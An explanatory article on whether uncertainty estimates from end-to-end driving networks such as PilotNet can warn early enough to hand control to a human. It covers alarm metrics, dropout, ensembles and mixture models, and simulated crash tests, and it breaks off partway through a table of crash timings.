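# Uncertainty of end-to-end driving policies as a trigger for human takeover

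## The handover problem in end-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network, or a chain of jointly trained networks, that turns input from cameras and other sensors into steering commands or a planned path. Most such policies learn by imitating human drivers, and they are least reliable in situations that were rare or absent in their training recordings. As a safeguard, researchers have proposed measuring the uncertainty of the policy's output while the car drives and passing control to a person or a backup system when that uncertainty rises. The safeguard prevents a crash only if the warning comes early enough for someone to act on it, and false alarms must be rare enough that people keep taking the warnings seriously.

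### How a policy learns to drive

Older self-driving software uses separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route through them. In an end-to-end system, the parts learn together, with driving itself as the goal. The term has broadened over the years. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) counts a system as end-to-end even when it contains recognisable internal stages such as maps and object lists, as long as training links those stages to the final plan.

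The usual training method is imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, records camera images and the human driver's actions, then adjusts the network until its output matches the driver's. The standard example is PilotNet, also known as DAVE-2, which NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of driving. They used the stretches in which the driver kept to a lane to train a network of 250,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) to minimise the squared difference between its steering command and the driver's. The network took the image from one front camera and output a single number, the inverse of the turning radius.

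On typical drives in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. If each human intervention is counted as six seconds, as in the same paper's simulated tests, that still means one intervention every five minutes.

Much of the research on uncertainty and takeover uses PilotNet or a close variant, but current planners are quite different. NVIDIA's own group stopped using a single steering angle as PilotNet's output. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the same angle takes a car along different paths depending on the vehicle, the road surface and the banking. A single angle also doesn't show where the car is heading next, and it is hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector. Later versions of PilotNet output a path of 100 points one metre apart, which a separate controller follows. According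 to Guan and colleagues, paths have since become the dominant output in end-to-end research, partly because other software can check a path for collisions before the car drives it.

End-to-end driving models have also grown much larger. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in images from several cameras, generates a written chain of reasoning and outputs 64 waypoints at ten per second, roughly six seconds of driving, with a delay of 99 milliseconds. The released version has a nominal ten billion parameters, about 40,000 times as many as PilotNet. It needs 21.52 GB of graphics memory, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The model was trained on 80,000 hours of data, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). KE:SAI's own camera-only policy has only 68 million parameters but drives better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5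 in the AlpaSim simulator. NVIDIA has since opened a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use, as the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型* (August 2026).

This gap matters for the handover proposal because several ways of estimating uncertainty run the network many times on the same image and compare the outputs. That takes little compute with PilotNet but a great deal with a model of Alpamayo's size. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), Alpamayo produces a single trajectory by default, though a setting can raise the number. A good result on a small steering network is therefore weak evidence about the planners that carmakers would now deploy.

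### Definite commands on unfamiliar roads

A network computes an output for every input, even one with nothing useful in it. When PilotNet was given a picture of a forest with no road, its first layers showed mostly noise, but its last layer still produced a turning radius, its only possible output. Training fits the output to human behaviour on images like the recorded ones but does not constrain it on very different images.

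Early systems provide real examples. DAVE, the small robot car that preceded PilotNet, consistently steered towards the sun when it was low on the horizon. For a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, NVIDIA's team tuned PilotNet with recordings from the course, which was set up during an unusually rainy spell. PilotNet drove worse when the weather cleared. The car then failed to stay in its lanes after the fencing and banners around the course changed, although the banners had no bearing on where the lanes ran. Bojarski and colleagues report that rapid retraining on site, using data that included the new light and objects, fixed both problems.

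Imitation learning can also fail because competent drivers seldom drift halfway out of a lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back. A small error takes the policy into a position that is rare in its training data, where its next output is likely to be worse, and the errors compound until the car leaves the road or hits something. PilotNet's designers countered this by adding artificially shifted and rotated images, each paired with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. This works for drifting within a lane, but not for kinds of road or obstacle missing from the training data, and *Alpamayo-R1* still describes current end-to-end systems as fragile in rare, safety-critical situations.

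A driving policy can also output a definite command while uncertain in an ordinary scene. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road that a car could pass on either side. If left and right are equally probable, a controller that minimizes expected squared error picks the average steering angle and aims straight at the obstacle. This average looks like any other steering command, so only the spread of possible steering angles shows that something is wrong.

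Researchers distinguish two sources of such spread. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data. If a network trained only on highways is used on a dirt track, many settings of its parameters would fit the highway data equally well but give different outputs on the track. Training on recordings from dirt tracks would reduce this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity in the situation, as when glare over-exposes the camera image and washes out the lane markings. Training on more over-exposed images would not recover the markings, though a better camera might.

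This difference affects whether a handover helps. A human driver has probably seen a dirt track before, so handing over control when epistemic uncertainty is high gives the car to someone better prepared. Handing over because the scene is ambiguous helps only if the human can see or infer something that the sensors missed. Neither uncertainty estimate is guaranteed to rise when it should. Guan and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated when conditions differ from those in training, meaning that they do not match the actual frequency of errors. Those are the conditions in which the estimates would be needed to trigger a handover.

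### Where the proposal came from

The idea is almost as old as neural driving. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a network that steered a vehicle from road images. A few years later, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau trained such a network to reconstruct its input image as well as steer, reasoning that a poor reconstruction meant an unfamiliar road. Over a quarter-mile test stretch, reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with steering error, and it rose at a fork and where one lane became two. The test vehicle used this signal to set its speed and to choose between networks trained for different roads. Pomerleau noted that the signal could also show when none of the networks could handle the road.

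The modern version draws on *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2017 position paper by McAllister, Gal and colleagues. The paper starts from the first death in a car with assisted driving, in which the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and passed the error to the motion planner. McAllister and colleagues argue for Bayesian deep learning, which treats a network's parameters as uncertain and so produces a range of outputs instead of one. They argue that every component should pass its uncertainty to the next, so that the final decision can allow for earlier mistakes. In their example, a car fails to detect that an oncoming vehicle is signalling a turn, but its estimate is uncertain enough that it still avoids a collision.

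That paper mentions handing control to a human only once, in brackets, as an example of how a car might explain itself: an alarm sounds when the vehicle does not know what to do and the passenger has to take over. It mainly argues for a car that acts on its own uncertainty. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, went further by setting thresholds that alert an operator, and tested them on PilotNet variants in a simulator. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) proposed another Bayesian steering network. By 2020 Angelos Filos and colleagues had a planner that queries an expert driver when it is too uncertain to suggest a safe action, and then learns from the answer, according to the abstract on the *Autonomous Driving* page of OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford.

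### The chain and its time condition

A handover prevents a crash only if the uncertainty signal rises before the failure and crosses the alarm threshold, a human or another system then responds to the takeover request (the signal that control is about to change hands), and the new controller brings the car back to safety. A good uncertainty estimate is therefore necessary but far from sufficient, because any later step can still fail.

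The chain also has to fit into the time available. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the crash that would otherwise follow. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first effective action on the wheel or pedals, and recovery time from that action until the car is out of danger. The condition is:

lead time > takeover time + recovery time

The early papers assumed these quantities. Michelmore and colleagues concluded that a warning of three seconds "could be sufficient to take an appropriate action", but their simulated car travelled at about 15 miles per hour, or 20 metres in three seconds, and no driver took part. The PilotNet team's six seconds covered retaking control, re-centring the car and switching the self-steering back on. *TakeAD* (2025), which collects takeover data to improve a policy, fixes the whole takeover at two seconds so that the car can return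 to a stable state. The "driver" there is another driving program that runs alongside the policy all the time, so the two seconds include no time for a person to turn their attention back to the road. How long people take has to be measured, and it depends heavily on what they were doing when the request came.

Sensor range limits how much lead time an uncertainty alarm can give. McAllister and colleagues point out that a laser scanner with a range of about 100 metres, on a car travelling at 30 metres per second, covers only about the next 3.3 seconds of travel. If the danger is a stationary object in the lane, uncertainty about it cannot rise before the sensors detect it, so the alarm can come at most about 3.3 seconds ahead. This limit does not apply to gradual changes such as thickening fog or a worsening road surface. Uncertainty alarms will therefore probably do better on slow changes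 in conditions than on sudden obstacles.

### Who receives control

How a takeover works depends on what the human is expected to be doing. The standard driving automation scale, SAE J3016, runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and the distinctions between Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises constantly. At Level 3, the user may look away but must respond when the car requests a takeover. At Level 4, the car must be able to reach a safe state without human help, within the conditions it was designed for.

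An alarm helps an attentive safety driver least, because that driver is already watching the system. NVIDIA's road tests always had such a person on board, and safety drivers step in on their own judgement. They also step in for many reasons besides imminent collisions. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) analyses the raw takeover logs of a current planner, in which navigation accounts for 35.8% of the issues and lane changes for 33.5%, both ahead of obstacle avoidance. A policy can take the wrong exit without any uncertainty. For safety drivers, the alarm is mainly useful when their attention lapses, and they need it more as the policy improves and takeovers become rarer. By 2020 the best PilotNet version averaged about 500 km of highway between takeovers, which is five hours of watching at 100 km/h.

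A user who is allowed to look away from the road relies entirely on the alarm to know when to take over, and if it doesn't sound, nobody is watching the road. Takeover time also includes noticing the request, looking up and understanding the scene.

An automatic fallback removes most of the takeover time because it responds almost at once. Guan and colleagues describe backup planners that switch to cautious braking or rule-based lane keeping when confidence is low. Slowing the car can also give a human more time to take over. However, emergency braking that triggers too often creates a risk of rear-end collisions, and an over-cautious monitor can leave the car crawling or stuck.

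### Counting alarms

The first step in evaluating an alarm is to sort its outcomes. Suppose a car records 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving, about 28 hours in total, and 100 of them end in a failure. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Failure follows | No failure follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 true alarms | 990 false alarms |
| No alarm | 20 missed failures | 8,910 correct silences |

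Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of failures that an alarm preceded, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe stretches that set off an alarm, 990 out of 9,900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that a failure followed, 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%. At these rates, the driver would get a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, summarizes this trade-off in one number. It equals the chance that the monitor gives a random dangerous case a higher score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are. If only 10 of the 10,000 stretches ended in failure, the same recall and false positive rate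 would yield 8 true alarms and 999 false ones, a precision below 1%. Real failures are far rarer than that, so a monitor with a respectable AUROC can still produce too many false alarms for any driver to tolerate.

All these figures also depend on what counts as a failure. The PilotNet simulator triggered a virtual intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Michelmore and colleagues scored their 2018 alarms twice, once against steering angles they had labelled unsafe by hand and once against simulated crashes. Studies should also report timing separately, because without a minimum lead time, an alarm half a second before impact counts as a true alarm.

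## How uncertainty is computed from a driving network

An ordinary steering network computes the same angle every time it receives the same image, so a single network's output has no spread. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore produce several slightly different networks, run them all on the image and compare the results. The methods differ mainly in how they produce these networks.

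### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which keeps the network from depending on any few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and using the resulting variation in the network's output as a measure of uncertainty (*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, 2015).

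In a steering network, the computer copies the current camera image T times and runs every copy through the network. A fresh random mask switches off different units in each pass, so each pass $t$ gives a slightly different angle $\hat{y}_t$. The car steers by the mean,

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t$$

and the variance serves as the uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{\,2} - \bar{y}^{\,2}$$

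The last two terms together give the variance of the passes. If four passes give 2, 3, 3 and 4 degrees, the mean is 3 and the variance is 0.5. If they give −6, 1, 5 and 12 degrees, the mean is still 3 but the variance is 42.5. The term $1/\tau$ accounts for noise in the data. It is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which images rank as most uncertain.

In their 2018 simulator study, Michelmore and colleagues ran 128 passes through a PilotNet variant because 128 copies fitted into one batch. An ordinary desktop computer kept up with the simulator's roughly six frames per second.

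Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, offer an intuitive explanation for why the spread of outputs across dropout masks is related to missing training data. A large network develops redundant ways of representing scenes that are common in training, so switching off some units barely changes its output. It lacks this redundancy for rare scenes, so its output changes more from mask to mask.

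The formal justification comes from Gal and Ghahramani, who showed that a network with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Driving studies do not always meet this condition. Michelmore and colleagues omitted dropout around the first and last layers in 2018, and in 2019 they applied it only to the last three layers.

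### Other ways to get several networks

Bayesian methods all try to estimate the posterior, the probability distribution over a network's weights given the driving recordings it was trained on. Weights that fit the recordings well get a high probability, and the posterior is wide when many different settings fit equally well. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a network of useful size.

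Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, fitted as closely as its form allows. The common "mean-field" version gives each weight its own independent bell curve, and training learns the curve's centre and width. To sample a network, the computer draws each weight from its curve. The mean-field version has roughly twice as many parameters as an ordinary network and is harder to train. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) points out that it also tends to underestimate uncertainty, because it ignores correlations between weights. Dropout is a form of variational inference too, with random on-off switches in place of bell curves.

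Hamiltonian Monte Carlo assumes nothing about the posterior's shape. It builds a long chain of weight settings, finding each new one by simulating a particle moving over the landscape of posterior probability. Given enough steps, the samples follow the true posterior. The method needs so much computation that in 2019 Michelmore and colleagues froze the layers that extract visual features and sampled only the last four layers, on greyscale images of 64 by 48 pixels. Their variational network had the same frozen layers. Since the samples from both methods share these layers, they extract the same features from an image and can disagree only about how to steer given those features.

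A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network settles into a different local optimum, and *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) attributes the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty to the resulting disagreement. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, lists as a known weakness of dropout that its estimates are less diverse than an ensemble's. But an ensemble requires training, storing and running every member, and *Mimir* (2025), a paper on an end-to-end planner, objects to ensembles for driving plans for this reason.

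| Method | Source of the different networks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random masks on one trained network | T runs per image |
| Variational inference | Draws from a learned curve around each weight | About twice the parameters, harder training, T runs |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A chain of weight settings that follows the posterior | Very long sampling, many stored networks, one run for each |
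| Deep ensemble | Separate training runs | K training runs, K stored networks, K runs per image |

At Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds per path, twenty passes run one after another would take about two seconds and shorten the lead time by that amount. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) avoids this delay by computing uncertainty only during training, where it uses five dropout passes to steer training towards situations in which the driving policy is unsure.

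### Measures for steering bins

For each image, some steering networks give a probability to each of several ranges of steering angle, called bins, instead of outputting a single angle. Michelmore and colleagues' 2018 version had 200 bins, each a quarter of a degree wide, between −25 and +25 degrees. The probabilities from a single ordinary run are a poor guide to uncertainty because they can be high even on images far from the training data, so the measures below compare $T$ dropout passes. Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability of bin $c$ in pass $t$, and $\bar{p}(c)$ is its average over all passes.

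The variation ratio counts how often the passes differ in their top choice. If $f$ is the number of passes that favour the most popular bin, then

$$\text{variation ratio} = 1 - \frac{f}{T}$$

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged probability is spread over the bins:

$$H = -\sum_c \bar{p}(c)\,\ln \bar{p}(c)$$

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes, which leaves only the part that comes from disagreement between them:

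$$I = H - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_c p_t(c)\,\ln p_t(c)\Big)$$

Suppose a car approaches a fork, and only two bins matter, left and right. In one case, half the passes give left a probability of 100% and the other half give right 100%. In the other case, every pass gives left and right 50% each. The averaged probabilities are 50/50 in both cases, so their entropy is the same, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats.

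| | Half the passes certain of left, half of right | Every pass 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of one pass | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information | 0.69 | 0 |

A network trained on many recordings of drivers going both ways at forks should learn to predict each branch with about 50% probability, and more recordings would not change that. An alarm based on mutual information would then stay silent, while one based on entropy would go off at every such fork, even where both branches are safe. Mutual information is therefore the better measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind for which a handover makes most sense. But it would miss ambiguities that a human could resolve, such as which branch leads to the destination.

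The variation ratio is less stable here. If every pass puts left at 51% and right at 49%, the ratio is zero, even though the network gives the two nearly equal probability. If small differences between masks make half the passes favor right, the ratio rises to 0.5.

All three measures also ignore the distance between bins. Passes split evenly between 1.00 and 1.25 degrees have the same entropy as passes split evenly between hard left and hard right, although the first disagreement is harmless. The variance of the angles would distinguish the two cases.

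The measure Michelmore and colleagues added in 2019 does take distance into account. Their "real-time decision confidence" is the probability that a sampled network's output falls within a chosen distance of the command the car is about to follow. They also work out how many samples $n$ are enough to estimate this probability to within an error $\theta$, with a chance $\gamma$ of being wrong:

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

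By this formula, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 samples per image. With 128 samples, the error bound at the same confidence is about 0.12, which is wide for a quantity between 0 and 1. The bound covers only sampling error. If the sampled networks poorly represent the range of networks consistent with the training data, taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but does not correct that problem.

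### When the average hits the obstacle

A short calculation shows why squared error sends a car straight at an obstacle that it could pass on either side. If a human driver is equally likely to steer 10 degrees left or 10 degrees right, a command $a$ has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-10)^2 = a^2 + 100$$

This is smallest at $a = 0$. Steering 10 degrees to either side, which would avoid the crash, gives 200 instead of 100. A network with steering bins can avoid this problem by taking the most probable bin instead of the average, as Michelmore and colleagues' classifiers do.

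Dropout variance is likely to stay small when drivers could steer either way around an obstacle, even if the network is steering towards it. PilotNet-style training minimises squared error, which pulls the network's output towards the average of what drivers did in similar scenes. If drivers in the recordings went left and right equally often, every dropout pass is likely to come out near zero. The variance would be 100 if half the passes came out at −10 and half at +10. To show that there are two good answers, a network needs an output that can represent both, such as a set of bins.

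### Two tests on road recordings

In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018), Alexander Amini and colleagues at MIT tested a variant of dropout on real driving. They fitted a Toyota Prius with sensors and recorded over seven hours of driving across various roads and weather. Their network had the same kind of input and output as the original PilotNet.

Ordinary dropout switches off individual units. But in the early layers of a vision network, neighbouring units in the same feature map (the grid of responses to one visual pattern) carry similar information, so switching off a few loses little of it. Spatial dropout instead switches off whole feature maps. Amini and colleagues compared the two methods by dividing the steering error by the predicted variance, which penalises large errors made with low uncertainty most heavily. Lower scores are better, and spatial dropout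 scored 1.74 against 2.67 for ordinary dropout.

The predicted variance also rose on tight bends, which were rarer in the recordings. Amini and colleagues inferred that uncertainty grows as data become scarce, and proposed using that uncertainty to blend human and network steering. Both results are weaker than they look. A method can lower its score by predicting more variance everywhere. Masking units also tends to change a large output more than a small one, so some of the extra variance on bends may come from the size of the steering command rather than the shortage of data.

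Loquercio and colleagues went after a different gap, the noise that the camera itself adds. Their method treats each pixel as a bell curve whose width comes from the camera's known noise level. Each layer then computes the mean and variance of its output from the means and variances it receives, so pass $t$ ends with a steering angle $\mu_t$ and a variance $v_t$ due to sensor noise. They combine this with dropout to get a total:

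$$\sigma_{tot} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[v_t + (\mu_t - \bar{\mu})^2\Big]$$

The first term is data uncertainty, and the second is the spread in the network's predictions between passes. The method works on an already trained network. It tries 20 dropout rates and keeps the one whose uncertainties best fit the actual errors, instead of reusing the rate from training.

Loquercio and colleagues tested their method on the Udacity collection of road recordings with 20 passes per image, which ran at about 10 images per second. They compared four methods by negative log-likelihood, a standard score that penalises both confident errors and needlessly wide estimates, with lower values better. Plain Monte Carlo dropout scored worst, at −0.72, although its steering was as accurate as any. Loquercio and colleagues' method scored −1.0 with equally accurate steering. A network trained to output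 its own variance scored best, at −1.1, but steered slightly less accurately, with a typical error of 0.11 against 0.09.

These open-loop results do not show how the uncertainty estimates change as a car gets into trouble. In a closed-loop test, the same group simulated a drone whose network corrected a conventional flight controller. Ignoring the corrections whenever uncertainty passed five times its usual level cut the tracking error by 2% on one unfamiliar manoeuvre and 8% on another. The gains were small, and the drone had a sound controller to fall back on.

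### One pass instead of many

A mixture density network avoids repeated runs by putting the spread into its output. It gives K possible answers at once, each with a weight $\pi_j$, a centre $\mu_j$ and a variance $\Sigma_j$. Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, split the total variance into two parts:

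$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\sum_{j}\pi_j\Sigma_j}_{\text{unexplained}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\pi_j\Big\|\mu_j - \sum_k \pi_k\mu_k\Big\|^2}_{\text{explained}}$$

The unexplained variance is the noise around each of the network's predictions, and the explained variance measures how far apart the predictions are. Choi and colleagues treat the explained variance as epistemic uncertainty and use it to switch a simulated car to a cautious rule-based controller. The calculation took 48 milliseconds, compared with 1,209 milliseconds for a method that needs 50 dropout passes.

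In a toy problem with no training data in one quarter of the input space, both parts rose in the empty quarter, while the dropout-based measures barely changed. But the explained part also rose when the training data contained two equally valid answers. At the obstacle, with answers at −10 and +10 degrees, it equals 100 however many recordings the network has learned from. Choi and colleagues describe a choice between two open sides as aleatoric, so their label for the explained part does not fit this case. An alarm based only on the explained part will sometimes request a takeover when the car has two safe options. Using both parts helps distinguish the two situations, because the unexplained part stayed low when there were two valid answers and was high when data were missing.

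### From steering angles to planned paths

Most current planners output a path, so the spread has to cover a series of positions. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* does this for predicted vehicle paths, using either dropout passes or an ensemble. If $p_t^{(m)}$ is the position at time $t$ in sample $m$ and $\mu_t$ is the mean position, the spread at that moment is a two-by-two covariance matrix:

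$$C_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_t^{(m)}-\mu_t\big)\big(p_t^{(m)}-\mu_t\big)^{\top}$$

The matrix separates spread along the road, which arises when samples brake at different times, from spread across it, which arises when they take different lanes. A simpler measure is the spread of the endpoints alone, but this grows with the length of the path. Two straight paths whose headings differ by 2 degrees are 35 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 3.5 metres apart after 100. A path planned over a fixed number of seconds is longer at higher speed, so endpoint spread would exceed a fixed threshold more often on a motorway than in a car park. Averaging paths is no safer than averaging angles, because the mean of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right of it goes through the obstacle.

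Diffusion planners, which turn random noise into a plan step by step, can produce many candidate paths for one scene. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates 128 candidates and examines their spread. A simple safety rule based on the candidates raised the driving score on a simulator benchmark by 1.7%. If candidates come from one set of weights and differ only in their starting noise, their spread shows how many different plans are likely under the network. That spread is closer to the 50/50 passes at the fork than to disagreement between networks, and it could stay narrow on a road unlike any in training.

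Some planners can also score a path they did not generate, by computing how probable it would be as human driving. In an ensemble of such planners, each member $k$ gives the same path $y$ a log-likelihood for the scene $x$, and the variance of these scores is the uncertainty:

$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\ln p_k(y \mid x)\big]$$

This measure handles the obstacle example well. If every member assigns a high likelihood to both the left and right paths, each path has a low $u$ even though the two are far apart. If some members assign a high likelihood to the left path and others a very low one, its $u$ is high. Because $u$ is computed separately for each plan, a car could use it to pick a path that all members rate as likely and ask for help only if there is none.

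### Does dropout measure ignorance?

An uncertainty alarm depends on the sampled networks disagreeing in situations the training data don't cover. There are several reasons to doubt that networks sampled with dropout will do so, starting with the dropout rate.

Take a network with dropout only on the inputs to its last layer. Let $h_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the current image, $w_i$ its weight and $q$ the chance that a feature stays on, with the usual rescaling by $1/q$. The variance of the output is then

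$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2$$

This formula does not include the number of training images. With the weights held constant, raising the dropout rate from 5% to 50% multiplies the variance by 19 without changing what the network has learned. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) lists the dropout rate among the values the user sets in advance, and Le Folgoc and colleagues note that users typically choose it for accuracy.

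Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the distribution of dropout outputs does not change when every item in the training set is copied any number of times, because the average training loss stays the same. By this measure, a network trained on a thousand copies of one observation is no more certain than a network trained on a single copy. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived. Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task*, summarise an earlier version of Osband's complaint, that dropout estimates risk and not uncertainty. Risk here means randomness that remains however much one learns, as in the tosses of a fair coin.

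A more serious problem for a takeover alarm is that the spread need not grow on unfamiliar input. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. With dropout on the hidden units, the variance at an input $x$ is a constant plus a sum of terms of the form $\max(0, a_i(x))^2$ with non-negative weights, where each $a_i$ is linear. Every term is convex, so the variance is too, and on a straight line between two inputs it can never exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If the variance is low at two groups of training examples, it must also be low everywhere on the line between them, even where there was little or no training data. The paper proves a similar limit for mean-field variational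 inference. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same kind of network did give higher uncertainty in the gap, so the problem comes from the approximations.

The proof does not cover PilotNet, which has many layers. Foong and colleagues also showed that with two hidden layers, dropout can in principle produce any pattern of variance, but in their experiments training often failed to find a good one. Driving systems that use dropout only near the output are more constrained, because the last-layer formula above is convex in the features. In these systems, an unfamiliar scene that activates few of the learned features would produce a smaller spread than an ordinary road.

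Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, saw the same weakness in practice. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on a wavy curve, leaving out data from the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both became less certain in the gap, but dropout's variance stayed about the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, dropout made large errors inside the hole in the data, yet its variance was the same there as outside. Their networks are much smaller than a driving policy, and they say that more experiments are needed before rejecting the method outright.

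Combining dropout networks from several training runs did widen the estimates in the gap, but it requires training an ensemble. This points to another weakness of dropout, that all samples from one network are masked copies of the same trained weights. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that the positions of the samples are an artefact of the design and are unrelated to what the data leave uncertain. *RBUE* (2021), which proposes an alternative, notes that dropout needs no extra memory but finds its passes so strongly correlated that they badly underestimate the variance. If the trained network doesn't respond to some kind of obstacle, most of its masked copies probably won't either.

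Ensembles reduce this problem but don't remove it. Osband and colleagues note that if a learning agent has never received a reward, every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in situations that none of them has met. Likewise, several steering networks trained on the same mostly straight roads could all steer straight ahead when something new appears in front of the car. To counter this, Osband and colleagues add a different fixed random function to each member. Training cancels the effect of these functions where there are data, and elsewhere they make the members' predictions differ.

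Gal, Hron and Kendall, who defend dropout, accept part of the criticism. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), they call the fixed rate a degeneracy and replace it with one that each layer learns from the data. Their training objective favors high dropout rates less strongly as the dataset grows, so the learned rates fall. In a test on a noisy straight line, they fell from near 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell with them. Michelmore and colleagues used this version in 2019, and their three layers settled at rates of 0.1, 0.08 and 0.08. Osband and colleagues reply that the method offers no guarantee of how fast the estimate improves or how far it is from the exact answer. Even with learned rates, all the samples still come from a single set of weights.

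A more practical defence is that an alarm does not need a correct posterior, only a number that tends to be higher when the car is about to fail. Foong and colleagues allow that a bad approximation could still give useful estimates that have little connection to the exact Bayesian answer. Djupskås and colleagues warn against reading dropout's output as epistemic uncertainty without empirical validation. For a takeover alarm, that validation means letting the network drive and checking whether the number rises before a crash.

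## Whether uncertainty rises before a simulated crash

Michelmore and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2018 on two PilotNet variants in a simple driving simulator from the online school Udacity. They used 24,496 images, holding back a fifth for testing and training both networks on the rest. The networks drove at about 15 miles per hour. One output a steering angle, and its uncertainty was measured by dropout variance. The other chose among ranges of steering angles, so its uncertainty could be measured in ways such as mutual information.

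Neither network drove well. The first crashed about twice per lap on average and the second between zero and one times, so the study had the crashes it needed.

### Warnings before five crashes

One test used 200 random still images rather than driving. A program drew the network's chosen steering angle on each image as a straight line about as long as three seconds of travel, and a person marked the angle as unsafe if the line ended off the road. Steering variance separated unsafe angles from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.64, only somewhat better than guessing. Mutual information did best, at 0.77. With a threshold set low to avoid misses, it flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones.

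These labels are crude because they treat the car's path as a straight line, while a car that holds a steering angle follows a curve. On a bend, even the correct angle can produce a line that leaves the road. The two scores also come from different networks that made different mistakes, which may explain some of the gap between 0.64 and 0.77.

In the other test, the bin network drove until it crashed. Michelmore and colleagues recorded its uncertainty at fixed times from one to six seconds before each crash, and compared it with the uncertainty at the same intervals before moments of normal driving. Mutual information separated the two groups best at three seconds. At that interval, it exceeded the chosen threshold before 73% of the crashes and 28% of the normal moments. An alarm set at this threshold would therefore multiply the odds of a crash three seconds later by about 2.6. If 1% of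 all moments come three seconds before a crash, between 2% and 3% of the moments with an alarm do.

The paper also lists the timing for the first five crashes:

| Crash | Threshold first crossed | Clearest peak | Time from crossing to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s before | 3.0 s before | 0.5 s |
| 2 | 7.5 s before | 5.2 s before | 2.3 s |
| 3 | 7.0 s before | 2.7 s before | 4.3 s |
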